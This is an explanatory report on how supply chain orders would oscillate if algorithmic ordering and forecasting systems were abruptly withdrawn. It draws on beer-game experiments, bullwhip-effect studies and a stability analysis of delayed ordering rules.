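# Oscillation and instability when algorithmic coordination is abruptly withdrawn

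## How orders move through a supply chain, and what algorithms do in it

A supply chain is the sequence of firms that make a product, move it and sell it. Goods travel down the chain towards the shopper and orders travel up it towards the factory, with delays in both directions. Firms have long used software to help manage those orders, and some now let it set the order quantities. At one of China's largest online retailers, a neural network sets how much of each product to buy. If a firm had to switch such a system off, people and simpler rules would take over while goods ordered weeks earlier were still in transit, and those people might not know why the goods had been ordered.

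### From the factory to the shelf

A brewery makes a case of beer and sells it to a distributor, who sells it to a wholesaler, who sells it to a shop, where a customer buys it. Each of these four businesses is a stage of the supply chain. None of them gets goods immediately. For example, the shop's order takes time to reach the wholesaler, the wholesaler takes time to fill it, and the truck takes time to arrive. The lead time is the total wait between placing an order and receiving the goods.

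In the meantime the shop sells from its stock, the goods it has on hand. If customers order more than that and agree to wait, the unfilled orders are the shop's backlog. Many shoppers buy elsewhere instead, and the shop loses the sale. The goods the shop has ordered but not yet received are its supply line. The supply line is easy to forget because it isn't visible in the storeroom, but with a long lead time it is often larger than the stock.

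The textbook way to decide on an order uses all of these quantities. The shop chooses a target, works out what it has and what is coming, and orders the difference:

order = target − (stock − backlog + supply line), or nothing if the result is negative

Under the order-up-to rule, a shop orders enough each week to bring its stock on hand and on order, minus any cases it owes customers, up to a target. If the shop sells four cases a week and waits four weeks for a delivery, its target is 4 × 4 = 16 cases. In a normal week, four cases arrive and customers buy all four, which leaves the shelf empty and 12 cases on their way from the three previous orders. The shop therefore orders 16 − 12 = 4. If customers wanted six cases one week, the shop would owe two, its total would fall to ten, and it would order six. As long as the target stays the same, the rule passes each week's demand up the chain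 unchanged. A buyer who saw the empty shelf and forgot the 12 cases already on order would order 16, four times what the shop needs.

Actual sales are less predictable than this, so firms add some safety stock to the target and revise the target when they expect sales to rise or fall. Ordering therefore depends heavily on forecasting.

### The beer game

Researchers and teachers study these decisions with the beer distribution game, a simulation from the 1960s that is closely associated with MIT. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, by Croson, Donohue and colleagues, uses the standard rules. Each week, every player receives a shipment and then an order from the customer below, fills the order from stock or adds it to the backlog, and finally makes the game's only decision, how much to order from the supplier above.

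The supplier normally fills an order two weeks after it is placed, and the goods take another two weeks to arrive, so the lead time is four weeks, or longer if the supplier has run out of beer. The classroom rules at Duke University have the same two delays of two rounds each. The factory has no supplier. It needs one week to start a batch and two to finish it, so its lead time is three weeks and its target is 12, compared with 16 for everyone else.

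Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of backlog, meaning a case owed to a customer, costs $1 a week. The team tries to minimise the total cost across all four players, so a retailer gains nothing by keeping a full shelf if doing so disrupts the brewery.

The game is hard because each player sees so little. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a game in which the players cannot talk to one another and only the retailer sees what shoppers buy. The wholesaler sees the retailer's orders and has to guess the reason for them. A jump from four cases to eight might mean that sales have doubled, or only that the retailer has become nervous.

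Croson and colleagues removed even the uncertainty about demand by announcing to all the players that customers would buy four cases a week for the whole game. They also started every stage with no stock, no backlog and the right amount of beer on the way, so ordering four cases every week would have cost the team nothing. The players' orders still swung, usually more widely the further a player was from the customers, a pattern researchers call the bullwhip effect.

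The game simplifies real supply chains. It has one product, the brewery can make any amount, and every supplier has exactly one customer, so nobody has to decide which customer will go short. In real chains that decision matters a great deal, and firms use software to help make it.

### What the software does

An algorithm may do any of four jobs in a supply chain, and a firm can automate one of them without the others.

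Forecasting means estimating future sales. For example, *Macy's rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool* (Stroh, 2026) reported that the American department store chain was moving an AI "forecast overlay" for its replenishment operations from a pilot to wider use, in the hope of having more products in stock. The word "overlay" suggests that the tool was added to an existing process, which would presumably remain if Macy's removed the tool.

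Ordering means deciding how much to buy, based on a forecast, a stock count and the goods already ordered but not yet received. Software that makes this decision has more authority than a forecasting tool, because its output commits money and triggers shipments.

Allocation means sharing out stock when there isn't enough. If a distributor has 60 cases and three wholesalers want 40 each, it could send 20 to each, or favour the one that sold most last year or the one closest to running out. A retailer with many warehouses has the same problem when it divides stock among them.

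Finally, software can carry information between stages. Walmart's stores send their sales data to headquarters several times a day, and the company uses it to coordinate shipments from its distribution centres and suppliers. In the beer game, this would be equivalent to letting the brewery see retail sales. Sharing data this way requires a connection and a willingness to share, but not AI, so a ban on AI need not affect it.

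*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of an algorithm with real authority over orders. It describes Tmall, the online retail platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba itself owns and sells more than 100,000 of the products there and keeps them in about 20 main warehouses, so over a million combinations of product and warehouse need regular orders. According to the paper, a single neural network has managed replenishment for all of them since October 2025. The company trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out decisions in a simulation and adjusts itself according to a score. The score used for this network combined how often a product ran out with how long goods sat in the warehouse.

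The network uses the order-up-to rule with a changing target. Each order is the target minus the stock on hand and on the way, or zero if the result is negative. The network computes the target for each product at each decision by weighting recent and longer-run sales, short- and long-range forecasts, and a constant. Forecasting and ordering therefore remain partly separate even here. Alibaba could switch off the ordering network and keep its forecasts, though the network could hardly run as designed without them.

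Before this, Alibaba ordered some products with earlier reinforcement-learning models and many others with predict-then-optimise, in which one program estimates demand from recent sales and another calculates the best order given that estimate. Xie and colleagues compared the new network with the older systems by simulating what those systems would have done in April 2025. The new network held about one day less of stock for imported products and two days less for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in how often products ran out. Alibaba valued the reduction at 350 million yuan, or 7% of an assumed inventory of 5 billion. These are the company's own estimates and depend on simulation, but they suggest a fairly modest gap between the newest algorithm and its predecessors.

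A person with a spreadsheet would be far slower than either algorithm. At one minute per decision, a single round of orders for a million combinations would take about 2,000 eight-hour working days, so whatever replaced the network at Tmall would have to be software too, at least for most products. Whatever takes over, whether people, rules or tools, is called the fallback. One practical advantage of predict-then-optimise as a fallback is that Alibaba could maintain it with engineers and one or two scientists, whereas its earlier reinforcement-learning models needed a dedicated team of specialists.

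JD.com, another large Chinese retailer, uses a newer kind of system in a smaller role, as an assistant to its planners. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant, which is built on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. When a planner asks for, say, the computer department's November sales plan, the assistant looks up the department's usual procedure, breaks the request into tasks, writes the database queries and analysis code, and returns a draft with an explanation. It can also recommend order quantities and allocations between warehouses, and it flags plans that are going off track. It cut the time planners spent each week on data processing and analysis by about 40%, and the share of orders that JD.com could fill from stock rose by roughly 2–3%. If JD.com withdrew the assistant, its planners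 would still know how to plan, but the same analysis would take them about two-thirds longer.

Both companies would say that they use AI in their supply chains, but they use different kinds, and the difference matters for any suspension. Statistical forecasting and machine-learning systems, which have been used in supply chains for years, take in sales figures and product data and return a number, usually the same one for the same data. Tmall's network is very large, but it is a system of this kind. Language-model agents work from written instructions, can use other programs as tools, and can explain a recommendation in words. They may also choose different orders on two runs from an identical position, as Long and colleagues found when they had such agents play all four roles in the beer game. They note that most uses of language models in supply chains outside the laboratory have so far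 been narrow. A rule that suspended only language models would stop JD.com's assistant and leave Tmall's ordering network running.

Authority over a single decision can also be split. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares a conventional stock rule alone, a language model alone, a language model that can override the rule's recommendation, and a language model that only supplies the estimates the rule uses. In other versions, a person makes the final decision or gives the model strategic guidance. Removing the language model affects each arrangement differently. A rule that the model could override can still place orders by itself, but a rule that relied on the model's estimates loses its inputs, and somebody must replace them quickly.

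It is hard to say how many firms have got this far, because surveys measure different things. Eurostat figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) show that about 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used some kind of AI, for any purpose, in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. For supply chains, the research firm Gartner (2026) expects spending on software with agentic features, meaning AI that can carry out tasks with some independence, to grow from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion in 2030. Only 5% of enterprises with supply chain software had adopted such features in 2025, according to Gartner figures in MHL News' *Agentic AI supply chain software to hit 53 billion by 2030*, and the firm predicts 60% by 2030. It also expects firms to deploy these tools more slowly than vendors release them. When Gartner (2026) surveyed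 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025, only 17% of their organisations were pursuing an immediate, transformational redesign of how they work. Overall, a few very large companies seem to depend heavily on algorithms for ordering, while many more have added AI to processes their staff still know how to run. If Gartner's forecasts are roughly right, the second group will probably make up a smaller share of firms over time.

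### Two effects of switching off

Suppose software had been placing the orders for the shop in the earlier example, with a target of 16 cases, and the shop then had to suspend it. The manager who takes over is less sure of the coming weeks' sales and wants one week's worth in reserve, so she raises the target to 20. That week the shop orders eight cases. From the next week on, it orders four a week for as long as customers keep buying four.

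Once the extra beer arrives, this shop permanently carries four more cases than before, which costs it $2 a week at beer game prices. This is a worse steady state, the condition in which a system settles. The shop also ordered double its usual amount for one week. That burst is part of the transient, the path a system follows after a change and before it settles, if it does settle. It was over almost at once for the shop, but the wholesaler received an order for eight cases and could not tell that shoppers were buying the same amount as before.

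Either effect can occur without the other. A fallback that forecasts as well as the software did might still set off a burst of orders because it starts from different targets. One that keeps the old targets might cause no burst but forecast slightly worse than the software did each week. The remedies also differ. Better tools and better-trained staff improve the steady state, while the size of the transient depends more on how fast the change comes and how much stock is available to absorb it.

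Based on Tmall's figures, if Alibaba went back to its older systems and their higher stock levels, it would eventually have to buy roughly 350 million yuan's worth of goods beyond what it was selling. Its suppliers might hardly notice if the purchase were spread over a year. If it came in a single round of orders, it would look to them like a surge in demand, and they would have to decide whether to hire, expand production and order more from their own suppliers. The 350 million yuan is calculated from the company's estimate, and nobody has observed such a switch.

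No government has suspended AI forecasting across a whole economy, so the effects have to be inferred from the theory of ordering, experiments with people and AI agents, and shutdowns and demand shocks that had other causes. The steady state after a withdrawal is easier to estimate, since a firm can simulate its fallback method and calculate the cost, as Alibaba in effect did. The transient is harder to predict because it depends on how firms at every other stage react to orders they cannot interpret. The questions are whether orders along the chain begin to swing when the algorithms stop, how far and for how long, and whether a slower withdrawal or more stock would make much difference.

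## Why orders vary more than sales

Orders rise and fall even when every forecasting system in a supply chain is running, so measuring what a suspension adds requires knowing how much they normally vary. In the bullwhip effect, orders vary more than sales, and they vary more at stages further from the customer. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, credits the name to executives at Procter & Gamble. Families bought the company's Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders for them fluctuated, and distributors' orders to Procter & Gamble fluctuated more.

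The usual measure is the bullwhip ratio, which is the variance of the orders a stage places divided by the variance of the demand it receives. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If a shop's weekly sales alternate between three cases and five, their variance is 1. If its orders alternate between two and six, their variance is 4 and the ratio is 4, even though the swings are only twice as wide. A stage with a ratio of 1 passes variation on unchanged, and one with a ratio below 1 smooths it.

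### Four reasons to order unevenly

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, started from conditions under which the bullwhip effect disappears: past sales don't help predict future sales, the supplier always delivers in full after the same delay, placing an order costs nothing, and the price never changes. A sensible shop would then keep a fixed stock target and order each week exactly what it had just sold. Relaxing these conditions one at a time produces four causes of the effect.

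If past sales help predict future sales, a shop that sells eight cases instead of its usual four may expect more good weeks. It orders eight to replace what it sold and a few extra to reach a higher stock target. The wholesaler sees only the order, treats it as demand, and adds a few extra of its own. Lee and colleagues proved that orders vary more than sales even when the shop forecasts as well as possible, provided that a high week makes another high week more likely. They also proved that a longer lead time widens the gap. If half of any departure from average sales carries over to the following week, their formula implies that the best possible orders for a shop with the beer game's four-week delay would have about 2.8 times the variance of its sales.

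Firms also order in batches because each order costs money to process and a full truck costs less per case than a half-empty one. In a simple example, 20 shops each sell about four cases a day, with a standard deviation of two, and order every five days. If four shops order each day, the wholesaler's incoming orders have the same variance as the shops' sales. If the ordering days are random, Lee and colleagues' formulas give a variance 17 times as large. If all 20 shops order on the same day, the variance is 321 times as large, because the wholesaler gets orders for about 400 cases on one day and none on the next four. Such bunching is common. Some manufacturers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week because many of their customers plan on the same monthly cycle.

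Price promotions also bunch orders. In one of Lee and colleagues' illustrations, shoppers' buying habits stay the same, but a retailer restocks to 30 units at the normal price and to 100 when the manufacturer offers a discount. After stocking up at the discount, it orders nothing for three periods, then buys just enough to stay at 30 until the next discount.

The last cause is scarcity. If the distributor in the earlier example shares out its 60 cases in proportion to orders, and one of the three wholesalers asks for 80 cases instead of 40, that wholesaler gets 30 and the others get 15 each. All three have a reason to exaggerate, and if they all ask for 80, the distributor may think demand has doubled. General Motors avoided rewarding phantom orders by allocating scarce cars according to each dealer's past sales.

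Lee and colleagues meant their account to correct earlier work that had blamed the bullwhip effect on poor decisions. In their model, orders swing even when buyers are rational. But mistakes also contribute. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed all four causes from the beer game, and orders still varied more up the chain, partly because players gave too little weight to orders they had placed but not yet received.

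A firm that suspends an ordering algorithm changes how it interprets its sales, and probably also how often it orders. Software can order every product every day at almost no cost, whereas a manager ordering by hand may well switch to one large order a week. Promotions and rationing depend more on suppliers than on the buyer's software, so they would presumably continue much as before, unless the suspension itself caused shortages.

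### How much variation a forecast adds

Forecasting is the cause researchers have found easiest to quantify. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) did this in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* for a shop whose forecast is a moving average of weekly sales over the last p weeks. The shop multiplies the forecast by the lead time, L, to get the target for its order-up-to rule.

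Suppose the beer game shop, with L = 4, averages its sales over ten weeks and normally sells four cases a week. One week it sells eight. The average rises by 0.4 and the target by 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the shop orders 9.6 cases, the eight it sold plus 1.6. (The model allows fractions of a case.) Ten weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average and the target falls by 1.6, so the shop orders only 2.4 cases even though it sold four that week.

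Each week's sales therefore affect orders twice, once multiplied by 1 + L/p and again, p weeks later, multiplied by −L/p. If sales in different weeks are uncorrelated, the variances of the two parts simply add up. Squaring the multipliers gives the bullwhip ratio:

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

This is a lower bound, and it is exact for a shop whose target is just L times the forecast. If a shop also recalculates its safety stock from recent forecast errors, its orders vary more, though simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that the bound stays close to the true figure.

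An order placed at the end of week t arrives at the start of week t + L, so L is one more than the number of full weeks in between. Chen and colleagues describe it as the lead time plus one. The four-week delay in the beer game already follows this timing, so L is 4 there. A firm that counts only the full weeks in between would call this a three-week wait and must add one to get L. Even when goods ordered in the evening arrive the next morning, L is 1 and the ratio is above 1.

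The model also assumes that the supplier always delivers on time and that the shop can return unwanted goods for free, so orders can be negative. Free returns are unrealistic but made little difference in the simulations. If weeks of high sales tend to follow one another, the bound is somewhat lower.

Suppose the software used the ten-week average, and the manager who takes over looks only at the last four weeks. The bound rises from 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12 to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. After the same week of eight sales, she orders 12 cases, and four weeks later she orders none. Taking square roots to compare standard deviations, her orders vary about 2.2 times as much as sales, compared with 1.5 times for the software, so the swings that reach the wholesaler are about 54% wider.

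All of this depends on the fallback using a shorter sales history than the software, which it may not. A manager who kept the target at 16 and ordered what she had sold each week would have a ratio of 1, well below the software's 2.12. But her target would be wrong whenever average sales changed. Withdrawing an algorithm could therefore make orders steadier but stock levels worse.

Two equally accurate forecasting methods can cause different amounts of variation in orders. Exponential smoothing, another standard method, gives the most weight to the latest week and steadily less to earlier ones. If a shop tunes it to have the same forecast error as the ten-week average, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of order variance to sales variance of about 3.04, compared with 2.12 for the average. Forecasting trends makes orders more variable still, even if sales have no trend, because the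 shop has one more quantity to keep estimating. A firm that wants to know how its fallback would affect suppliers therefore needs to simulate the orders as well as check the forecasts.

Losing access to retail sales data has a separate effect on order variability. Consider three stages, each with L = 2 and a five-week average. If the retailer shares its sales data, all three forecast from what shoppers buy, and each stage's ratio comes from the same formula, with L now the sum of the lead times up to that stage, so L = 6 for the third. If the retailer stops sharing, the other two have to forecast from the orders they receive, and the stages' ratios multiply instead.

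| Stage | Variance of orders relative to customer demand, data shared | Data not shared (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (retailer) | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 4.49 |
| 3 | 6.28 | 9.53 |

Without the data, the ratio at the third stage rises by about half. The retailer is unaffected because it sees its customers directly. But most of the variation remains even when every stage shares all its information and uses the same method. A suspension would cause this rise only if it also cut the data link or removed the only software that could use the data.

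### Measurements in real firms

Economists long expected production to vary less than sales, the opposite of the bullwhip effect. Repeatedly changing the rate of production is expensive, because the factory pays overtime in busy months and has idle machines in slack ones. A manufacturer can avoid this expense by producing at a steady pace and letting its stock rise and fall. Early tests gave this idea, called production smoothing, little support, and Miron and Zeldes (1987), in *Seasonality, Cost Shocks, and the Production Smoothing Model of Inventories*, described the overall verdict as quite negative. Twenty years later, though, production smoothing became a serious objection to the claim that the bullwhip effect is everywhere.

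*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of the goods flowing into each American industry with the variance of its sales. Wholesale industries amplified variation, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. With seasonal variation removed from the data, 61 of 75 industries showed a bullwhip effect, compared with only 39 when it was left in.

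Seasons make such a difference because firms can predict them. A toy maker can start building up stock for Christmas in the summer, so its production varies less over the year than its sales. It may still overreact to every unexpected jump in sales. A single ratio combines both effects, so a large enough Christmas peak can hide the overreaction.

Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, suspected that combining firms' data into industry totals hid the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than demand. They used the quarterly accounts of more than 4,000 public American companies from 1974 to 2008. The accounts do not record orders, so Bray and Mendelson estimated them as the cost of goods sold plus the change in inventory. Orders varied more than demand at about 65% of the firms. The variance of orders exceeded that of demand by a mean of 15.8%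 and a median of 6.7%. The mean was about 20% in manufacturing and 18% in wholesaling, while retailers as a group had no significant bullwhip effect.

Combining these firms into broader and broader industries shrank the average excess from 15.8% to 5.5%, then 1.2%, then −1.7%. An unexpected rise in orders at one firm tends to cancel out a fall at another, but seasonal changes don't cancel out, since all toy shops are busy at Christmas. Industry totals therefore keep the seasonal variation, which firms smooth, but lose much of the unexpected variation, which firms amplify. The firm-level figures are probably the better guide to what a supplier experiences, because most suppliers sell to particular customers, not to an industry average.

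Even firm-level accounts omit much of the variation in orders, because they combine a whole quarter and many products. If the 20 shops in the earlier example all ordered on the same day, their quarterly orders would look almost perfectly smooth. This aggregation probably explains part of the gap between Bray and Mendelson's average of 1.16 and the ratios of 2 to 5 in the worked example, which are for weekly orders of one product. When Bray and Mendelson checked industry data, they found little difference between monthly and quarterly figures, but they had no weekly data.

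Changes in demand that firms learned about less than three months ahead accounted for an estimated 51% of the amplification, and changes they knew about more than nine months ahead for 30%. The short-notice changes are presumably more harmful, since suppliers have little time to react.

*Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2015), a later study of the car industry, argued that researchers had been wrong to treat smoothing and amplification as opposites. Bray and Mendelson fitted a model to the production and sales of 162 car models from 20 manufacturers, and used it to estimate how much production would have varied if the manufacturers had ignored the cost of varying it. Production was on average 2.2 times as variable as sales, and 99% of the car models showed the bullwhip effect. Yet they estimated that the manufacturers smoothed production by at least 5% for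 three-quarters of the car models, and that production would have been 22% more variable on average without deliberate smoothing. A firm can therefore smooth its production and still send its suppliers orders that vary more than its sales. The 22% depends on the fitted model being right, but the argument is persuasive.

Some person or program has to do the smoothing, so if a manufacturer switched off the software that spread its production over the months, its output could become more variable even if its forecasts stayed the same. An ordering algorithm can be responsible for only part of the total variation, so it would help to know where in a firm the variation arises. For this reason, Jin, DeHoratius and Schmidt (2017) looked separately at shipping, manufacturing and ordering in *In search of intra-industry bullwhips*.

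The field data cover the years in which firms adopted computers, though they contain no withdrawals. Bray and Mendelson compared 1974–1994 with 1995–2008 and found that the average bullwhip had fallen by a third. They chose 1995 because economists often date the information age from then. Leaving seasonal variation aside, the excess at Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery, fell from about 80% of demand variance before 2000 to almost nothing afterwards. Over those later years the company shared sales data and forecasts with its suppliers and promised not to change an order for three months after placing it, neither of which needed AI.

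The fall in the ratio is not enough evidence that taking the technology away would raise it by a similar amount. Many other things changed after 1995, and Cachon and colleagues looked for a similar decline in their industry data but found mostly stable figures. Firms also had years to reorganise around their new systems, whereas a sudden suspension would give them no such time to adjust.

### Before and after the switch

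All these ratios describe firms that keep ordering the same way. A firm can use them to compare how much its orders usually vary under the software and under the fallback, as in the increase from 2.12 to 5, but neither number includes the week of the switch.

In that week, the beer game shop replaces a ten-week average of sales with a four-week one. Suppose the ten-week average was four cases. If the four-week average is also four, the target stays at 16. If it is five, the target jumps to 20 and the shop orders about four cases more than it has just sold. If it is three, the target drops to 12 and the shop orders nothing. The long-run bound is 5 in all three cases.

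Such accidents would mostly cancel out across a retailer's thousands of products, but not during a seasonal rise in sales, when nearly every product's four-week average is above its ten-week average. A retailer that made the switch in late November without allowing for Christmas would raise most of its targets at once, just before sales fell.

If the wholesaler uses a ten-week average, the shop's unusual order stays in its forecast for ten weeks and then drops out, which causes a second disturbance in the opposite direction. If the wholesaler has just lost its own software, it may be changing its rule in the same week. The formula for the bullwhip ratio assumes that every stage's rule stays fixed, and it averages over all weeks, so it can't show how high orders would peak after a switch or how long they would take to settle.

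## Why a chain overshoots after a single change

The disturbance may end with the unusual order that a shop places when it changes its rule, or that order may set off swings that last for months. The bullwhip effect is amplification, which means that swings widen from one stage to the next. Oscillation means that orders or stock at a single stage rise above the level where they should settle, fall below it, and rise again. A shop can oscillate by itself, and a chain can amplify without oscillating if each stage adds a little to one large order from below and then goes back to normal.

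If each swing is smaller than the one before, the oscillations are damped and the transient eventually ends. If each swing is larger, the oscillations grow until they reach a limit, such as a shop cutting its orders to zero.

Adding up the variation over a whole disturbance can hide its peak. Li and Dörfler (2024), in *Mitigating Transient Bullwhip Effects Under Imperfect Demand Forecasts*, compared two ways of ordering after the same disturbance. One produced a tall spike in orders that soon died away, and the other a smaller deviation that lasted longer. A standard measure, which adds up squared deviations over time, favoured the first. Li and Dörfler proposed measuring the worst possible peak instead, because a firm's warehouses and trucks have limited capacity.

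### Ordering dinner until it arrives

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, which the journal *Management Science* published in 1989, proposed a rule to describe how people order when they can't work out the best answer. They have three reasons to order: to replace what they expect to sell, to close the gap between the stock they have and the stock they want, and to keep enough goods on the way. The rule combines them:

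order = expected demand + α × [(target stock − stock) + β × (target supply line − supply line)], or nothing if the result is negative

A manager who is happy with her stock and her supply line orders only the expected demand. If she is short, she adds a share of the shortfall to her order each period. This share is the correction rate, α. If α is 0.25 and she is eight cases short, she orders two extra cases this week, and some more next week if she is still short.

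The target supply line is the quantity that must be on its way to keep deliveries coming at the right rate. For the beer game shop, it is 12 cases just before each order. The supply-line weight, β, is the share of the supply line that the manager counts. If β is 1, she counts a case on a truck as much as a case on the shelf, and if β is 0, she ignores every order until it arrives. When α and β are both 1, the formula reduces to the order-up-to rule.

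Sterman illustrated the danger of a low β with a diner who orders dinner whenever he is hungry. He is still hungry after ordering, so he orders another dinner each time the waiter passes. By the time the first one arrives and he stops, many more are on their way. The same logic works for hammering a nail until it no longer sticks out, because each blow takes effect at once and there is no supply line to account for.

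### One increase in demand

Sterman used records of the beer game to test whether people order this way. He collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with accurate enough records. Their 44 players were a mix of MIT students and business executives. Record-keeping was slightly worse in the games with the wildest swings, so the sample leans a little towards better players.

Every stage started with 12 cases in stock. Customers bought four cases a week until week 5, when they began buying eight a week for the rest of the game. The players didn't know demand would change, and only the retailers could see it when it did. The averages for the 11 games were as follows.

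| | Highest weekly order (cases) | Week of highest order | Largest backlog (cases) | Largest stock (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 5 | – | – |
| Retailer | 15 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 16 | 46 | 41 |
| Distributor | 27 | 21 | 45 | 49 |
| Factory | 32 | 20 | 23 | 50 |

In the games, customers raised their purchases once, by four cases a week. The factory's orders rose by 28 cases a week, seven times the customers' increase, and peaked about 15 weeks later. Backlogs were generally largest between weeks 20 and 25. The surplus peaked between weeks 25 and 30, when the beer that players had ordered during the shortage arrived. One full swing took 21 weeks on average. The games ended after about 36 weeks, too soon to show whether the swings were dying out.

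The average team spent $2,028, about ten times the $204 that Sterman's rule would have cost with the best α, β and targets. That benchmark used only the information the players had, so ignorance of customer demand doesn't explain the difference.

Sterman then estimated α and β for each player. On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in orders. The median player had an α of 0.28 and a β of 0.30, according to Croson and colleagues, whereas costs were lowest when both were 1. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line.

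Two of the factories show the effect of β. One player corrected 65% of any shortfall each week and ignored the supply line. When the distributor's orders rose from four cases to 20, this factory's orders rose from four to 50. Its stock later reached 69 cases, just as the distributor cut back to about five a week. Another player counted the whole supply line and corrected 35% of any shortfall. This factory's distributor raised its orders even higher, to 50 cases, but the factory's own orders rose by only about 85% as much. The player stopped increasing orders before the backlog peaked because enough beer was already on the way.

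Few of the players saw their own part in this. When Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell to between zero and 12. Some refused to believe the true figures. Many said they could have done better with a better forecast of demand, but even a perfect forecast wouldn't stop a manager who ignores the supply line from ordering too much. A firm that had just suspended its forecasting software would be especially tempted to blame poor forecasts, and might work on rebuilding them when the trouble lay in how its staff counted goods on order.

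Sterman himself raised a serious objection to applying these estimates to real firms. He did not find it credible that managers forget their own orders, and suggested that the problem in real markets is that many competitors place orders without knowing about one another's. A firm with good purchasing records might therefore have a β close to 1, even with people in charge. But people don't always use the information they have. Croson and colleagues' players could look up what they had on order, and their median β was only 0.08, even though they knew that customers would always buy four cases. The players in these experiments were not taking over from software, so the estimates show how people may order in a suspension, but not how experienced buyers would.

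### Eight more cases in stock

The effect of β is easy to work out by hand for the same shop, with its empty shelf and four-week wait for deliveries. In week 1, a manager takes over from the software and wants eight cases in reserve. Customers keep buying four cases a week, and the wholesaler always delivers in full.

If α and β are both 1, she orders 12 cases in week 1 and four in every week after that. Her shelf is still empty in weeks 2, 3 and 4, but she knows the extra eight cases are coming, so she waits. The adjustment ends when they arrive in week 5.

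Now suppose that she corrects only half of the shortfall each week (α = 0.5) but forgets the supply line (β = 0). In week 1 she orders eight cases, four to replace her sales and four towards the reserve. The shelf is still empty in weeks 2, 3 and 4, so she orders eight again each week. She has now ordered 16 extra cases, twice as many as she wanted, and none has arrived.

| Week | Delivered | Stock at end of week | Ordered |
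|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| 13 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 14 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 16 | 2 | −2 | 9 |

The stock is exactly right in week 6, and the manager goes back to ordering four cases. But 22 cases are already on their way instead of the usual 12, so the stock keeps rising until it reaches 18 in weeks 9 and 10. She orders nothing from week 8 to week 11, so nothing arrives from week 12 to week 15. The stock falls back to zero, and in week 16 she owes her customers two cases.

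If she carries on this way, the stock peaks again at 20 cases in week 23 and at almost 20 in week 37. The shop has settled into a cycle of about 14 weeks, in which it orders between zero and nine cases for customers who always buy four. The wholesaler sees the shop's orders double for a month, shrink, and then stop for another month.

A manager with the same α of 0.5 who counted the whole supply line would also order eight cases in week 1, so the first order was not the mistake. Over the next three weeks, the second manager would order 6, 5 and 4.5 cases, and her stock would rise to eight without exceeding it. Her supplier would also find these orders easier to fill than a single order of 12.

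A slower correction helps a forgetful manager too. If α is 0.25 and β is 0, she orders six cases in each of the first four weeks. Her stock still overshoots, peaking at 11 in weeks 11 and 12, but the oscillation is damped. The stock dips to just under seven in week 20 and then settles close to eight.

### How much delay a rule can stand

Somewhere between an α of 0.25 and one of 0.5, damped swings turn into lasting ones, and the exact point depends on the delay. Let e(t) be the stock at the end of week t minus the target, so e is −8 in week 1. Four cases of each delivery replace that week's sales. Only the correction that the manager ordered four weeks earlier changes the stock, so if β is 0:

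e(t) = e(t−1) − α·e(t−4)

To find out whether the error shrinks, try a solution of the form e(t) = zᵗ, where z may be a complex number. This gives z⁴ − z³ + α = 0. The error dies out if all four solutions for z have a size below 1, and it grows if any of them is larger. At the boundary between the two, z has a size of exactly 1 and can be written as cos ω + i sin ω, which describes a wave that repeats every 2π/ω weeks without growing or shrinking. Since α = z³(1 − z) has to be a positive real number, the smallest solution is ω = π/7, and the limit is

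α = 2 sin(π/14) = 2 cos(3π/7) ≈ 0.445

The wave at this limit repeats every 14 weeks, about the length of the cycle in the worked example. The manager who corrected half of her shortfall was just over the limit.

For any delay, the error settles only when α lies between zero and 2 cos(kπ/(2k+1)), where k is the lead time minus one. Levin, Kuruklis and others proved this condition before Matsunaga gave it in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*. The upper limit is 0.618 for a lead time of three weeks, 0.445 for four, 0.347 for five, 0.285 for six and 0.241 for seven. The first of Sterman's two factories had a three-week lead time, a β of 0 and an α of 0.65, which is slightly over the limit.

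Staying under the limit guarantees only that the swings die out. To avoid overshooting in the four-week example, a manager who ignores the supply line would have to keep α at or below 27/256, or about 0.105. Recovery would be slow, because she would make up only about a tenth of her shortfall each week.

These limits matter for a suspension because manual work takes time. When a manager with an α of 0.4 ignores her supply line and waits four weeks for deliveries, her swings die out. If her orders spend an extra week waiting for a signature, the lead time rises to five weeks, the limit falls to 0.347, and the same ordering rule produces swings that grow. Working from week-old stock figures has the same effect, because she again responds to an error one week later. *Supply and Production Networks*, which models supply chains with equations from physics, also found that delays in determining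 stock levels are destabilising.

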